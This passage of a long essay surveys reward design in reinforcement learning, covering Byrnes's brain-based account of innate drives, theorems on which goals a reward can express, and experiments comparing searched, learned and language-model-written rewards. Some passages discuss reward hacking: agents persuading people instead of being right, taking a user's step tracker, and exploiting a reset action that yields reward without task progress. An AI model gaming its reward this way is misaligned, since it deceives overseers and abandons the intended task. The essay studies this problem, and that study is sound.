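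The reply is convincing for goals that people can check afterwards. Byrnes concedes that it does not work for AI safety research, where an agent might learn to persuade people instead of being right. So reward hacking could hold back the research that might make agents safe but do little to slow other research.

A third reader worried more about what an agent would learn to want. Many goals fit the same past rewards, so an agent might learn one that its designers did not intend. Byrnes thinks that an agent that never stops learning would usually correct such a mistake, because acting on the wrong goal would bring a disappointing reward. The exceptions are actions the agent can't undo and experiences it avoids. For example, someone who refuses an addictive drug never gets the reward that would change their mind.

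One reader raised an objection that was in effect an argument for an outer search. If every mistake in an environment is fatal, an agent can't learn from its mistakes there, but evolution can, because other animals survive. The reader suggested that this outer process is why people care about the real world and not just about pleasant feelings, and that designers should therefore do some of the learning outside the agent. Byrnes agreed that evolution had built in useful rewards, such as the fear of heights, but denied that an agent without such help would necessarily chase the reward signal itself. He expects it to want whatever usually comes just before the reward, such as somebody pressing the button.

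### The brain as a precedent

Byrnes uses the brain as his example of a reward function that came from a search. He also takes it as a sign that some reward functions produce agents that care about others. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, explains and argues for his theory.

The theory divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers. The learning part, which includes the cortex, the cerebellum and the striatum, starts out knowing very little and builds a model of the world from experience. The steering part, which consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem, is largely innate and produces the rewards and other signals that train the learning part. It has its own simple visual system, which detects faces, movement and threats before the cortex has learned what they are.

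People also find abstract things rewarding or painful. A scientist who makes a mistake in front of a colleague she admires feels ashamed, but evolution can't have built in the concept of a scientist. To explain this, Byrnes proposes that the learning part contains circuits called Thought Assessors, which learn to predict what the steering part is about to do. When someone tickles a baby, for example, the steering part detects slight danger in a safe setting and triggers laughter. A Thought Assessor learns which patterns of thought come before laughter. Years later, a joke can produce a similar mix of threat and safety, and the Thought Assessor helps trigger the same innate response.

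The evidence fits the theory but doesn't test it as a whole, and the essay describes the theory as "far from validated in its details". A 2023 study in *Nature* found that the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem contain a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types, as one would expect if most of the brain's detailed evolved design were there. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons signal how closely a note matches the song of an older bird, and these error signals weaken when the bird sings to a potential mate. The reward therefore depends on a learned memory and on the social setting. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which suggests that a brain can use many training signals at once.

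Neuroscientists also disagree about whether the brain does reinforcement learning. In the comments on his call for a new field, Byrnes calls the question "definitely controversial" and says the answer depends on the definition. The brain does not do reinforcement learning if the term covers only the algorithms in current AI papers, but it does if the term covers any system in which rewarded behaviour becomes more common.

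Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argue against the idea that the brain assigns economic values to things. Byrnes partly agrees in *Steve Byrnes's Shortform*. He thinks a sandwich has no fixed predicted reward, because the brain predicts reward for a particular thought about eating it. He has also moved one brain region, the pallidum, out of the learning part of his model and dropped several hypotheses that turned out to be wrong. His broad division of the brain could still be right despite such changes, but engineers could not yet copy a reward function from it.

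The essay applies the theory to the bitter lesson, which it accepts for the design of networks and learning rules. But it says researchers have hardly explored the signals that networks should learn from, and it recommends studying how the brain produces them. This comes close to arguing that reward is exempt from the lesson. If the theory is right, evolution built a fairly general learner and put much of its specialized design into the rewards.

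However, evolution found the specialized design by searching, not from a theory of what animals should want. The biology therefore supports a detailed, built-in reward more than a hand-written one. It also suggests an answer to the objection that searching takes too many resources, since researchers might copy some of what evolution found without repeating the search. The essay warns that we might understand the brain perfectly and still not know how to steer a superintelligence.

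### What a field of reward design would do

Byrnes wants researchers to find out what kind of reward function, if any, would lead a powerful agent to care about people. His case for such a field does not depend on his forecast that searching for reward functions will take too many resources. Even if searches took few resources, somebody would still have to choose the candidates and how to score them, and a poor choice of either could lead the search to select a dangerous reward function.

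This view depends on how much the reward shapes an agent. Byrnes compares a person who learns to drive in about a week with self-driving cars, which took dozens of experts, 15 years and $5 billion. Commenters on his post attributed little of this difference to the reward. They replied that the person has already spent years learning about the world and that engineers designed roads and cars for human drivers. Byrnes thinks today's language models get most of their behaviour from imitating human text, and his warnings are mainly about future agents that learn almost everything from reward.

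A reader of the companion post suggested searching for good rewards in simulations where many agents interact. Byrnes replied that researchers first need theory to find a family of reward functions that includes at least some good ones. Trial and error could then help set the numbers in those functions. As an example, he said that people's innate drives vary in strength and that either extreme tends to cause serious psychological problems, but that he would not know how to work out the best strengths without experiments.

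However, the small agents that make such experiments practical may be the least informative about safety. An agent that can't take the step tracker from its user will look harmless under a reward that would make a stronger agent take it. The simulation can also differ from the real world in important ways. In Byrnes's example, an AI learns to feel compassion for other AIs but remains indifferent to people.

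## Whether every goal can be expressed as a reward

Leaving reward to people makes sense only if a reward can express whatever goal they have. If no reward expresses a goal, neither an engineer nor a search can find one. The assumption that every goal can be expressed as a reward is called the reward hypothesis, and Bowling and colleagues turned it into a theorem with five conditions. Some familiar goals fail at least one of these conditions, but a reward can often still express such a goal if it takes more into account.

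### Goals as preferences over histories

Bowling and colleagues describe a goal as a set of preferences over histories. A history is the full record of what the agent observed and did up to some point. Because outcomes can depend on chance, the preferences must also cover gambles, such as a 75% chance of one history and a 25% chance of another. The environment limits which histories can occur but is not part of the goal.

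The first four conditions are the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proposed in the 1940s for rational choice under uncertainty:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: someone who prefers tea to coffee also prefers a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water.
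- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Continuity lets a designer set a numerical penalty for a flat battery. Suppose the office manager prefers a can to nothing, and nothing to having to rescue the robot. Then there must be some gamble between a can and a rescue that she finds exactly as good as nothing. Let a can be worth 1 and nothing be worth 0. If that gamble gives a 75% chance of a can, the penalty c for a rescue satisfies 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × c = 0, so c = 3. If she needs a 10 in 11 chance of a can to find the gamble as good as nothing, c is 10.

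Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences obey these four axioms exactly when every outcome can be assigned a number, called its utility, such that the preferred of two gambles is always the one with the higher average utility. To turn utility into reward, Bowling and colleagues set each step's reward to the change in utility it brings. If a history's utility goes from 0 to 2, then to 5, then to 4, the rewards are 2, 3 and −1, which add up to the final utility of 4.

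The four axioms are enough for every goal to be expressed as a reward. But this reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, and computing it could take more memory than any real agent or observer has. Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. Expressing every goal this way requires a fifth axiom.

### How a step changes what comes after it

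Bowling and colleagues call the new axiom temporal γ-indifference. Take two histories, A and B, and put the same step t in front of both. The axiom requires this to multiply the strength of the preference for A over B by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1. The factor may depend on t but not on A or B. Preferences contain no numbers, so the axiom takes the form of indifference (~) between two gambles:

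1/(1+γ) · (t, then A) + γ/(1+γ) · B  ~  1/(1+γ) · (t, then B) + γ/(1+γ) · A

Suppose A has utility 8, B has utility 2, and step t brings a reward of 1 with a discount of 0.5. Then "t, then A" is worth 1 + 0.5 × 8 = 5, and "t, then B" is worth 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. The weights in the gambles are 2/3 and 1/3.

| Gamble | Average utility |
|---|---|
| 2/3 chance of "t, then A", 1/3 chance of B | 2/3 × 5 + 1/3 × 2 = 4 |
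| 2/3 chance of "t, then B", 1/3 chance of A | 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 8 = 4 |

The two gambles are equally good, as the axiom requires, and the gap in value between A and B has shrunk from 6 to 3. If "t, then A" were worth only 1, the gap would go from 6 to −1, and multiplying 6 by a factor between 0 and 1 can't give −1. The axiom therefore rules out goals in which an earlier step reverses the ranking of two later ones.

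According to the theorem, preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a Markov reward r and a discount γ such that

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

and average utility ranks all gambles as the person does. This is the familiar sum of discounted rewards, except that the discount may vary from step to step. A discount of 1 gives a plain total, and a discount of 0 ends an episode.

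### A task that no Markov reward captures

Two years before this theorem, Abel and colleagues showed that no Markov reward can express some simple tasks. They imagined a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learner, Bob, who only sees rewards. In one version, Alice's task is a set of acceptable policies, and her reward has to make all of them optimal and every other policy worse.

Suppose the soda-can robot goes back and forth between a kitchen corridor and a lobby corridor. In each, it can keep left or keep right. The staff don't mind which side it chooses, as long as it is the same side in both corridors. Let k_L and k_R be the rewards for keeping left and right in the kitchen corridor, and l_L and l_R those in the lobby corridor. If both acceptable policies are optimal, they earn the same amount V on a round trip, and the rest follows:

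k_L + l_L = k_R + l_R = V

(k_L + l_R) + (k_R + l_L) = (k_L + l_L) + (k_R + l_R) = 2V

The second line adds up the earnings of the two policies that switch sides. Together they earn 2V, and neither can earn more than V, so each earns exactly V, which makes the unacceptable policies optimal too. For example, if the designer sets rewards of 3 for left and 1 for right in the kitchen corridor, and 0 for left and 2 for right in the lobby corridor, both acceptable policies earn 3, but keeping left and then right earns 5. Discounting doesn't help, because it only rescales the lobby rewards. Letting the two acceptable policies earn slightly different amounts doesn't help either, because the two pairs always have the same total.

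The task violates the fifth axiom because the better side in the lobby is the one the agent kept to in the kitchen corridor.

The designer can solve the problem by giving a reward of 1 whenever the robot keeps to the same side as in the previous corridor, and 0 otherwise. With γ at 0.9, a robot that never switches earns 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, and one that switches every time earns 0. This reward depends on history, but it is Markov again if the robot's state includes the side it last used. *Reward machines* generalize this approach. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains that they keep just enough memory to make a history-dependent reward Markov, so that standard learning algorithms still work. In the corridor task, the memory only has to store which of two sides the robot last used. In the worst case, a goal could depend on every detail of the past, and with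 ten possibilities at each step there are 10²⁰ histories of length twenty.

Abel and colleagues also sampled random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of these sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one tended to grow as the acceptable policies became less alike. Tasks without a suitable reward therefore aren't isolated exceptions among random tasks, but people's goals are not random sets of policies, so the result doesn't show how often a real designer would encounter such a task.

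### Several objectives

Most jobs involve more than one aim. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied to Silver and his co-authors that a single number cannot do justice to them. Silver's group had pointed out that a reward can be a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues answered that some good compromises never win under any weighting. Suppose the soda-can robot has three plans for a day:

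| Plan | Cans | Courtesy points | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rush | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Tiptoe | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Balance | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If the weights add up to 1, at least one of them is 0.5 or more, so either Rush or Tiptoe scores at least 5, while Balance always scores 4. However, a defender can drop the weights and reward the robot at the end of the day with the lower of its two totals. This reward is still a single number, and it makes Balance the best plan.

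This works if the manager cares about how each day turns out, but not if she cares about the averages over many days and wants the lower of those to be as high as possible. A robot that tosses a coin each morning between Rush and Tiptoe averages 5 on both counts, so she would prefer it to all three plans. No reward can rank the plans that way, because the coin toss earns the average of what Rush and Tiptoe earn and can't beat both. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved more generally, in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, that if a goal depends only on the expected totals of several rewards, a single Markov reward can express it only if the goal amounts to a weighted sum of those totals.

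Limits on an average cause similar trouble. Suppose the manager wants as many cans as possible with at most one complaint a day on average. She prefers a careful robot (5 cans and 1 complaint a day) to a hasty one (9 cans and 2 complaints) because the hasty one breaks the limit. Now suppose either robot stays parked on half the days. The hasty one then averages 4.5 cans and one complaint, which meets the limit, while the careful one averages 2.5 cans. She now prefers the hasty one, a reversal that independence forbids.

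Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, think many biological drives have this form, as when an animal gathers food while keeping its risk of death below a set limit. They concede that having several drives is not itself a problem, since a fixed formula can combine them and the state can include whatever changes their weights.

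A defender can replace the limit with a penalty. If each complaint subtracts 4.5 cans, the careful robot scores 0.5 a day and the hasty and parked robots both score 0, so the manager gets the robot she wants. But this penalty ranks the half-time robots in the wrong order. Whether that matters depends on whether the reward must rank every policy correctly or only make the best one optimal. Skalse and Abate show that if a task is just one fixed policy without randomness, some Markov reward always makes that policy optimal. They still want the reward to rank all policies correctly, because an agent in a complex environment rarely finds the best one, and the reward must then distinguish between the others it might find.

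Some people would put safety above everything else. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) defines a "Safety First" axiom, under which any chance of a particular terrible outcome, however small, is worse than every safe alternative. With a penalty of 1,000 for injuring someone, a robot would accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of injury to collect one more can, because the risk lowers its expected reward by only 0.1. A higher penalty only reduces the risk the robot will accept. The axiom violates continuity, so the goal needs a reward of two numbers that the agent compares in order, safety first and then cans to break ties.

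One reply is that hardly anyone wants safety to take absolute priority. If moving carried a one-in-a-billion risk of injury and staying parked carried none, a Safety First robot would never leave its charger. People who accept that risk for a clean office kitchen give injury a finite weight, even if they don't like to say what it is.

Using several numbers extends what rewards can express. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that they can capture any set of deterministic policies, which would include those of the corridor robot. Vamplew and colleagues add a practical advantage. An agent that learns about cans and courtesy separately can adapt almost at once when the manager changes her priorities, whereas an agent that has only seen their sum has to learn again.

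### Risk

Many people would rather have 5 for certain than a 50% chance of 11, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists usually model this caution with a function that rises more slowly as the amount grows, such as the square root. The certain 5 is then worth 2.24, and the gamble is worth 0.5 × 3.32 = 1.66.

Doing the same with rewards requires taking the square root of their total. Taking the square root of each reward doesn't work, because four rewards of 1 would still add up to 4, while the square root of their total is 2. Skalse and Abate proved that no other Markov reward would work either, at least for discounts of 0.5 and above. If two Markov rewards rank all possible sequences of steps the same way, one return is a rescaled copy of the other, possibly with a constant added. Markov rewards fail here because a cautious agent's next choice depends on how much it already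 has.

Adding memory fixes this problem too. If the state includes the running total, the designer can set the reward at each step to the change in the total's square root. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) calls such a total the "stock" and shows that adding it to the state widens the range of objectives that distributional dynamic programming can optimize.

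Some attitudes to risk cannot be expressed as a reward, even with memory. Abel and colleagues' *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* cites a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options, so holding both preferences violates the independence axiom.

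Bowling and colleagues reply that how people choose is separate from the goals they would express, and that their theorem concerns goals that someone can state rationally. This is a fair answer if the choices are mistakes, but it is less convincing when someone understands the arithmetic and still wants the certain million.

Many common learning algorithms also violate independence, because they add a bonus for keeping the agent's choices random, which helps it explore. If two actions are worth 5 each, a typical form of the bonus makes the choice between them worth 5 + ln 2 ≈ 5.69, while a coin toss by the environment between the same outcomes is worth 5. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) removes the conflict by applying independence to chance events in the environment but not to the agent's own choices. The extra 0.69 is then the value of having options. The scope of an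 axiom is therefore partly a design decision, and rationality alone does not determine a single set of goals.

### What the agent could have done

Some instructions are about what the robot could do. A manager might tell it that it must always be *able* to return to its charger, whether or not it does. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal. An ordinary reward depends on where the robot is and what it does, not on whether the building has a route back to the charger.

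For any one building, a designer can work out which squares the robot couldn't return from and penalize them. The same penalties would be wrong in a building with a one-way door in a different place. Skalse and Abate proved that, in general, each environment has a suitable reward, but no single reward works in all of them unless the task doesn't actually depend on the environment. Abel and colleagues found the same for some tasks in their 2021 paper.

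A defender can point out that Bowling and colleagues let the designer observe more than the agent does. If those observations include a floor plan, the rule "penalize squares with no way back" is the same in every building. But then a person or program has to have and check the floor plan of each new building. Skalse and Abate consider this contrary to the spirit of reinforcement learning, in which an agent should be able to pursue a task in a place nobody has mapped.

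### Goods that people cannot compare

The completeness axiom requires that, for any two outcomes, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. In *Three Dogmas*, Abel and colleagues doubt that people can always compare outcomes this way, and give as examples happiness and justice, and a walk on the beach and eating breakfast. Being unable to compare two outcomes is different from being indifferent between them. Someone who is exactly indifferent between two jobs would take the first if it paid a dollar more, but someone who can't compare them would probably still be unable to choose.

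Hamidi and Deacon extend the objection to evolution, arguing that it has no complete ranking of outcomes, since nothing makes grass better or worse than grasshoppers. This is true, but it is a weaker objection than the one about people, because evolution does not have to choose between grass and grasshoppers.

A defender's best reply is that an agent does have to choose. A robot with one hour left has to spend it on something, and a reward can at least make its choices consistent. But the reward then contains a trade-off nobody believed in. This can also happen when a machine learns the reward. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that the usual way of collecting human judgements makes people pick one of two options, even when they find the two incomparable. A reward model will treat such a forced answer the same way as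 a real preference.

### From a reward that exists to one that somebody can supply

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare rewards to the words of a language and take their meaning to be the preferences they express. A reward of 7 therefore means nothing on its own, and two reward functions with different numbers can mean the same thing. On this view, the theorem of Bowling and colleagues guarantees that a complete set of preferences can be translated into a reward, but leaves open where the preferences come from and how anyone would write them down.

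The break-even gambles illustrate the gap between knowing that a suitable reward exists and constructing it. The manager's answer of 75% fixed one number, the penalty for a rescue. A robot that distinguishes 50 situations and has four actions could need 200 such numbers. A robot with a camera will meet more situations than anyone could ask the manager about. Vamplew and colleagues similarly argue that even if a squirrel's behaviour amounts to maximizing a single reward for survival, knowing this does not help anyone construct that reward.

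Abel and colleagues give an efficient method for finding a reward. Given an environment and a set of acceptable policies, it either produces a suitable Markov reward or determines that none exists. But Alice must first know the environment exactly and list the acceptable policies. With four states and three actions there are only 81 deterministic policies, but with ten states and four actions there are more than a million. If she can already say which of them are acceptable, Bob has little left to discover. Bowling and colleagues make a similar criticism of defining goals this way, since it seems to reduce intelligence to carrying out a policy that the goal already contains.

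The theorems therefore do not favour a hand-written reward. A reward model could predict the manager's answers to questions that nobody had time to ask. If people's preferences satisfy the five axioms, there is a Markov reward for the model to find. If they don't, the reward model has the same problem as the engineer. Skalse and Abate note that most reward-learning algorithms fit a single Markov reward to their data, and so assume that such a reward can express the person's goal.

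The results also have little bearing on the internal rewards that an outer search finds, such as the bonus for new squares, because Abel and colleagues explicitly set aside how a reward affects an agent's learning.

Learning the reward may even have an advantage when a goal depends on the past. In the corridor task, a person had to notice that the reward should depend on the side the robot last used. A reward model that scores whole recordings could learn this from the staff's judgements, without anyone working out in advance which parts of the past matter.

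## Whether searched or learned rewards do better than hand-written ones

Even when a suitable reward exists, a machine may not find one better than an engineer would write. Researchers have been testing this since 2009, mostly in grid worlds, video games and robot simulators. In each test, they compare rewards by a standard that the search doesn't change, usually a score that people chose in advance. A searched reward counts as better if agents that learn from it do better by that standard.

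A reward can raise the score in two ways. It can help an agent learn the same behaviour sooner, or it can lead the agent to different behaviour. One kind of bonus can only do the first. It gives each state s a number Φ(s) and pays the agent the change in that number when it moves to the next state, s′:

bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose Φ falls by 0.1 for every square between the soda-can robot and a can, and γ is 1. Each step towards the can adds 0.1 to the robot's reward and each step away subtracts 0.1, so pacing back and forth gains nothing. The best route to the can stays the same, but the robot now gets feedback along the way. If the designer rewarded each step towards the can with 0.1 and didn't penalize steps away, the robot could collect the bonus forever by pacing.

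Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, note that a bonus that leaves the ranking of behaviours unchanged can still make learning faster or slower. Most searches also consider rewards that change the ranking, so we can't tell from a higher score whether the agent learned faster or learned different behaviour.

### Searches in small worlds

Singh and colleagues searched for reward functions by brute force, training a new agent on every candidate. Each candidate assigned a reward to every combination of a few features, such as whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty.

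This only works in a very small world. With 11 possible values for each combination, two yes-or-no features give 11⁴ = 14,641 candidates, and four give about 46 quadrillion.

In 2010 Scott Niekum, Andrew Barto and Lee Spector used genetic programming instead. Each candidate was a small program that computes a reward. The search altered and recombined the programs whose agents had the highest fitness across a range of environments. They expected such searches to help most when environments vary or change, or when agents have short lifetimes. Programs can express more than a short table of numbers can, but the search still needed many training runs.

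Both projects used fitness as the fixed score, and mainly compared agents trained on searched rewards with agents trained on fitness itself. The results therefore show that agents can learn better from a searched reward than from the designer's own score. They are weaker evidence that searched rewards can beat rewards an expert has carefully tuned.

### Learning the reward by gradient

Zheng, Oh and Singh avoided training a new agent for each candidate. Their agent contains two neural networks, one for the policy, with settings θ, and one for the internal reward, with settings η (eta). The policy learns from the designer's reward plus λ (lambda) times the internal reward. The reward network changes only in ways that should increase the designer's reward. One round of learning goes as follows:

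1. The agent plays an episode with its current policy.
2. It adjusts the policy to increase the total J of both rewards: θ′ = θ + α∇J(θ), where α is the step size.
3. It estimates how the designer's total, J_D, would change if θ′ changed slightly. It reuses the same episode for this, and corrects for the fact that the new policy would choose those actions with different probabilities.
4. It calculates how θ′ would have differed if the internal reward had been slightly different.
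5. It multiplies the results of steps 3 and 4 to get the effect of the internal reward on the designer's total, and moves η in the direction that increases this total.

Suppose the soda-can robot stands at a fork, goes left half the time, and finds a can worth 1 there. Let η be a single number, the internal reward for going left, starting at 0. With λ at 1 and α at 0.1, a policy with one setting moves from θ = 0 to θ′ = 0.1 × (1 + η) × 0.5 = 0.05. Each extra unit of η would have added 0.05 to θ′, and each extra unit of θ′ adds about 0.25 cans. The effect of η on the number of cans is therefore about 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125. Because this is positive, the method raises η.

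Zheng and colleagues tested the method on 15 Atari games, measuring performance by each game's own score. Agents with the learned reward did better than ordinary agents on all 15 games, and by more than 10% on nine. However, they tried 24 combinations of settings for the learned-reward agents on each game and reported the best, while the ordinary agents kept their default settings. Some of the gain may come from this extra tuning.

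They also ran a test on five simulated robots that received reward only every 20 steps, this time without such tuning for each task. The learned reward helped four robots and hurt one. When they trained the policy on only the learned reward, three robots did about as well as with both rewards, one did worse and one did better. The learned reward evidently served much of the same purpose as the designer's.

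*What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2020) treats the reward as a place to store knowledge. Singh and Silver co-wrote it, although both later signed "Reward is Enough". The team trained a single reward network over many lifetimes, each starting with an untrained agent. The agents learned only from this network's output. The fixed score for the network was the designer's reward summed over a whole lifetime.

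In one grid world, the agent could collect objects A, B and C, whose values stayed the same within a lifetime but differed between lifetimes. A was worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. The learned reward led agents to avoid B, try A and C, and then keep collecting the better of the two. In a harder version, the agent needed a key to open boxes. Agents with the designer's reward never learned to open any, while those with the learned reward came close to the best possible strategy. In a third version, A and C swapped values every 250 episodes, and the learned reward began to discourage agents from collecting the object that was currently worth more a few episodes before the swap.

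These comparisons give the learned reward an unfair advantage, because it was learned over many earlier lifetimes. A fairer comparison is with methods that carry a learned policy from one lifetime to the next, and the best of these learned faster than agents with the learned reward. But when the researchers reversed the agent's controls, so that "left" moved it right, the carried-over policies did badly, while the learned reward still worked. It also worked for agents that could move diagonally and for agents with a different learning algorithm.

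This differs from Booth and colleagues' finding that hand-written rewards often suited one learner and failed with another. Zheng and colleagues explain the difference between a learned reward and a learned policy with the textbook's distinction: a reward encodes what to achieve, and a policy encodes how to achieve it. The transfer results fit this explanation, though they come from one small world. But the same reward also encoded how to explore, which looks more like advice on how to act than a description of what to achieve.

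People can narrow the search by listing events that might deserve a reward. The Capture the Flag agents evolved their internal rewards from such a list, which included tagging an opponent who was carrying the flag, while match results remained the fixed measure of success. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards*, think evolution takes too much computation. They also use a list of events, but they use gradients to learn how much weight each event gets in the internal reward. Their method adjusts the weights so that the internal reward pushes the policy in a direction closer to the one in which the designer's reward would push it.

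In one of their tests, the designer's reward for eating an apple or poison arrives ten steps late, whereas the internal reward arrives at once. The method tries to preserve the designer's aim, so the gain is mainly in speed. Wang and colleagues report faster learning and better results than rival methods in five domains. Qian and colleagues' reward-learning program beat the winner of a 2020 autonomous-driving competition in the competition's simulator. In both cases, people supplied the measure of success.

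### Rewards written by language models

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, had the language model GPT-4 write reward functions as code. GPT-4 received a description of the task and the simulator's source code, with any existing reward code removed. It wrote 16 candidates, and the system trained an agent on each. The system then gave GPT-4 the candidate with the best task score and a record of how each part of that reward had changed during training, and asked for improved versions. Each run had five rounds, and five runs per task produced up to 400 candidates.

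One reward for turning an object in a robot hand was 0.5 times a term for the right orientation, plus 0.3 times a term for keeping the fingers close, minus 0.2 times a penalty for spinning too fast.

Eureka's rewards beat the hand-written ones on 83% of 29 tasks, with an average improvement of 52% on a normalized scale. The hand-written rewards came from the researchers who designed the tasks, and the learning algorithm's settings suited those rewards. The final scores came from new training runs, so they don't simply reflect lucky runs during the search. This is strong evidence that the search improved on the experts' published rewards, but weaker evidence that experts could not have matched it, since they weren't given the 400 training runs per task that the search used.

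Eureka also relied on human knowledge. GPT-4 had learned about robots and programming from text people wrote, and people supplied the task score. The search mainly replaced the engineer's trial and error.

A task score can be as hard to write as a reward, so Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, searched for a reward without one. They started from a single instruction, to win races while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. In each round, a language model wrote ten rewards and a filter selected five for training. A model that can interpret video then compared the resulting drivers in pairs, and one of the researchers wrote comments on the winner. After four rounds, they gave a final driver a full-length training run and compared it with Sony's champion agent. Experts had refined that agent's reward over a long time.

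They ran ten searches of each kind. They counted a driver as clean if it spent no more time off the track or touching other cars than the worst of five Sony agents did.

| Search | Clean drivers | Better than Sony's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ten candidates a round, human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One candidate a round, human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Ten candidates a round, AI comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

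The search could beat the expert reward but usually did not. It also took fairly little training, about as much as five full-length runs, to train twenty drivers for a fifth of the normal time and one at full length. The human comments mattered a great deal. Without them, rewards tended to get worse from round to round, even though the video model agreed with human judges 74% of the time and the judges agreed with each other 79% of the time. This supports Mathewson's proposal that people should judge behaviour instead of writing formulas.

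*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, compares six published search methods on 21 simulated robot tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote the rewards for all six methods, and five of them trained 40 agents per search. One method was slightly ahead in three of the four groups of tasks, but the differences were mostly unclear. The researchers also tested 30 design choices, and only four clearly helped. They then tried 24 configurations of one method, and the resulting configuration and a close variant came out ahead of all six published methods.

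The researchers draw two "small bitter lessons" from this work: search can beat hand-written rewards, and it can beat intuition about how to design the search. Their experiments support the second lesson. They rely on Eureka for the first because they compare search methods with each other, not with agents trained on hand-written rewards.

In three of the four groups of tasks, four of the six methods also used the benchmark's own hand-written reward to choose among the candidate rewards that trained the agents. *GRACE* (2025) instead evolves reward code to fit an expert's demonstrations. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* automates more of the process by training the model that proposes the rewards, but it still needs a measure of how well the resulting agents perform.

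### A search for innate drives

Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, published the plan and statistical tests for a search for rewards before running it, which makes it harder to pick a flattering comparison afterwards. The agent moves around a grid with keys, doors and boxes. Each candidate reward consists of four drives, which respond to seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something, and opening or closing a door or box.

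Each drive has a need h between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5. An event lowers the need by an amount called its relief, and the need may refill over time. The internal reward at each step is the drop in the weighted sum of squared needs:

r = V(before) − V(after), where V = Σ w h²

The search chose a weight w, a relief and a refill rate for each drive, 12 numbers in all. In the winning reward, the weight for picking something up was 0.632, and a single pickup permanently reduced the need to zero. The first pickup therefore gave a reward of 0.632 × 0.5² = 0.158, and later ones gave nothing.

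Metoyer tried 120 candidate rewards chosen by CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that shifts its search towards candidates that have done well, and another 120 chosen at random. Testing them on two tasks and retesting the best took 1,560 training runs. The fixed score was the average success rate over all of training, so an agent could raise it by learning sooner or by succeeding more often in the end. The final comparison used 20 new runs for each reward on each task, and included a task that the search had not used.

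| Reward | First search task | Second search task | Unseen task | Unseen task solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.286 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0 of 20 |
| Bonus for novelty | 0.603 | 0.006 | 0.064 | 0 of 20 |
| Best random candidate | 0.867 | 0.294 | 0.298 | 0 of 20 |
| Best CMA-ES candidate | 0.837 | 0.349 | 0.457 | 4 of 20 |
| Hand-designed drives | 0.903 | 0.073 | 0.768 | 20 of 20 |

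The CMA-ES reward beat the task reward alone on every task, including the unseen one. But the hand-designed drives, from an earlier paper by Metoyer, solved the unseen task in every run. On that task, the drives responded only to picking up a key and opening the door that was initially locked, so a person had already picked out the events that mattered. On the second search task, where the drives responded to any pickup and any door, the CMA-ES reward did much better than the drives.

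Metoyer suggests, but has not tested, that the searched reward failed because it gives a bonus for only one door. In the third task, which was not used in the search, the key is in a side room, so the agent may collect that bonus before it reaches the locked door. If so, the search found a reward that suited the two tasks it was run on. A person who knew the third task could easily write a better one, although a search that included tasks with several doors might have found one too.

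Metoyer then gave the agent an extra action, absent during the search, that instantly set all needs to zero. New agents trained on the CMA-ES reward scored 0.829 on the first task without this action and 0.136 with it, which is worse than the 0.286 that agents reached with the task reward alone. The agents with the reset action collected almost all the internal reward available, 0.637 out of 0.640 per episode, but only 4 of 20 learned the task.

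Late in training, the agents pressed the reset button on only 7.9% of steps, compared with 14.3% for an agent choosing at random among the seven actions. Their behaviour stayed fairly close to random. The internal reward probably no longer indicated progress, because they could collect it without going near the key. In the earlier paper, agents with hand-designed drives also stopped solving the task when they had such an action, even though solving it was still the best policy under their reward.

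Hand-written and searched rewards therefore shared this weakness. Metoyer recommends including likely exploits in the environments used for the search. That should help with exploits people can foresee, but people could also account for those when writing a reward by hand.

### Faster learning or different behaviour

Sorg's fishing experiment separates the two effects, faster learning and a changed goal, most clearly. The best internal reward got long-lived agents to fish sooner, but it steered shorter-lived ones away from fish.

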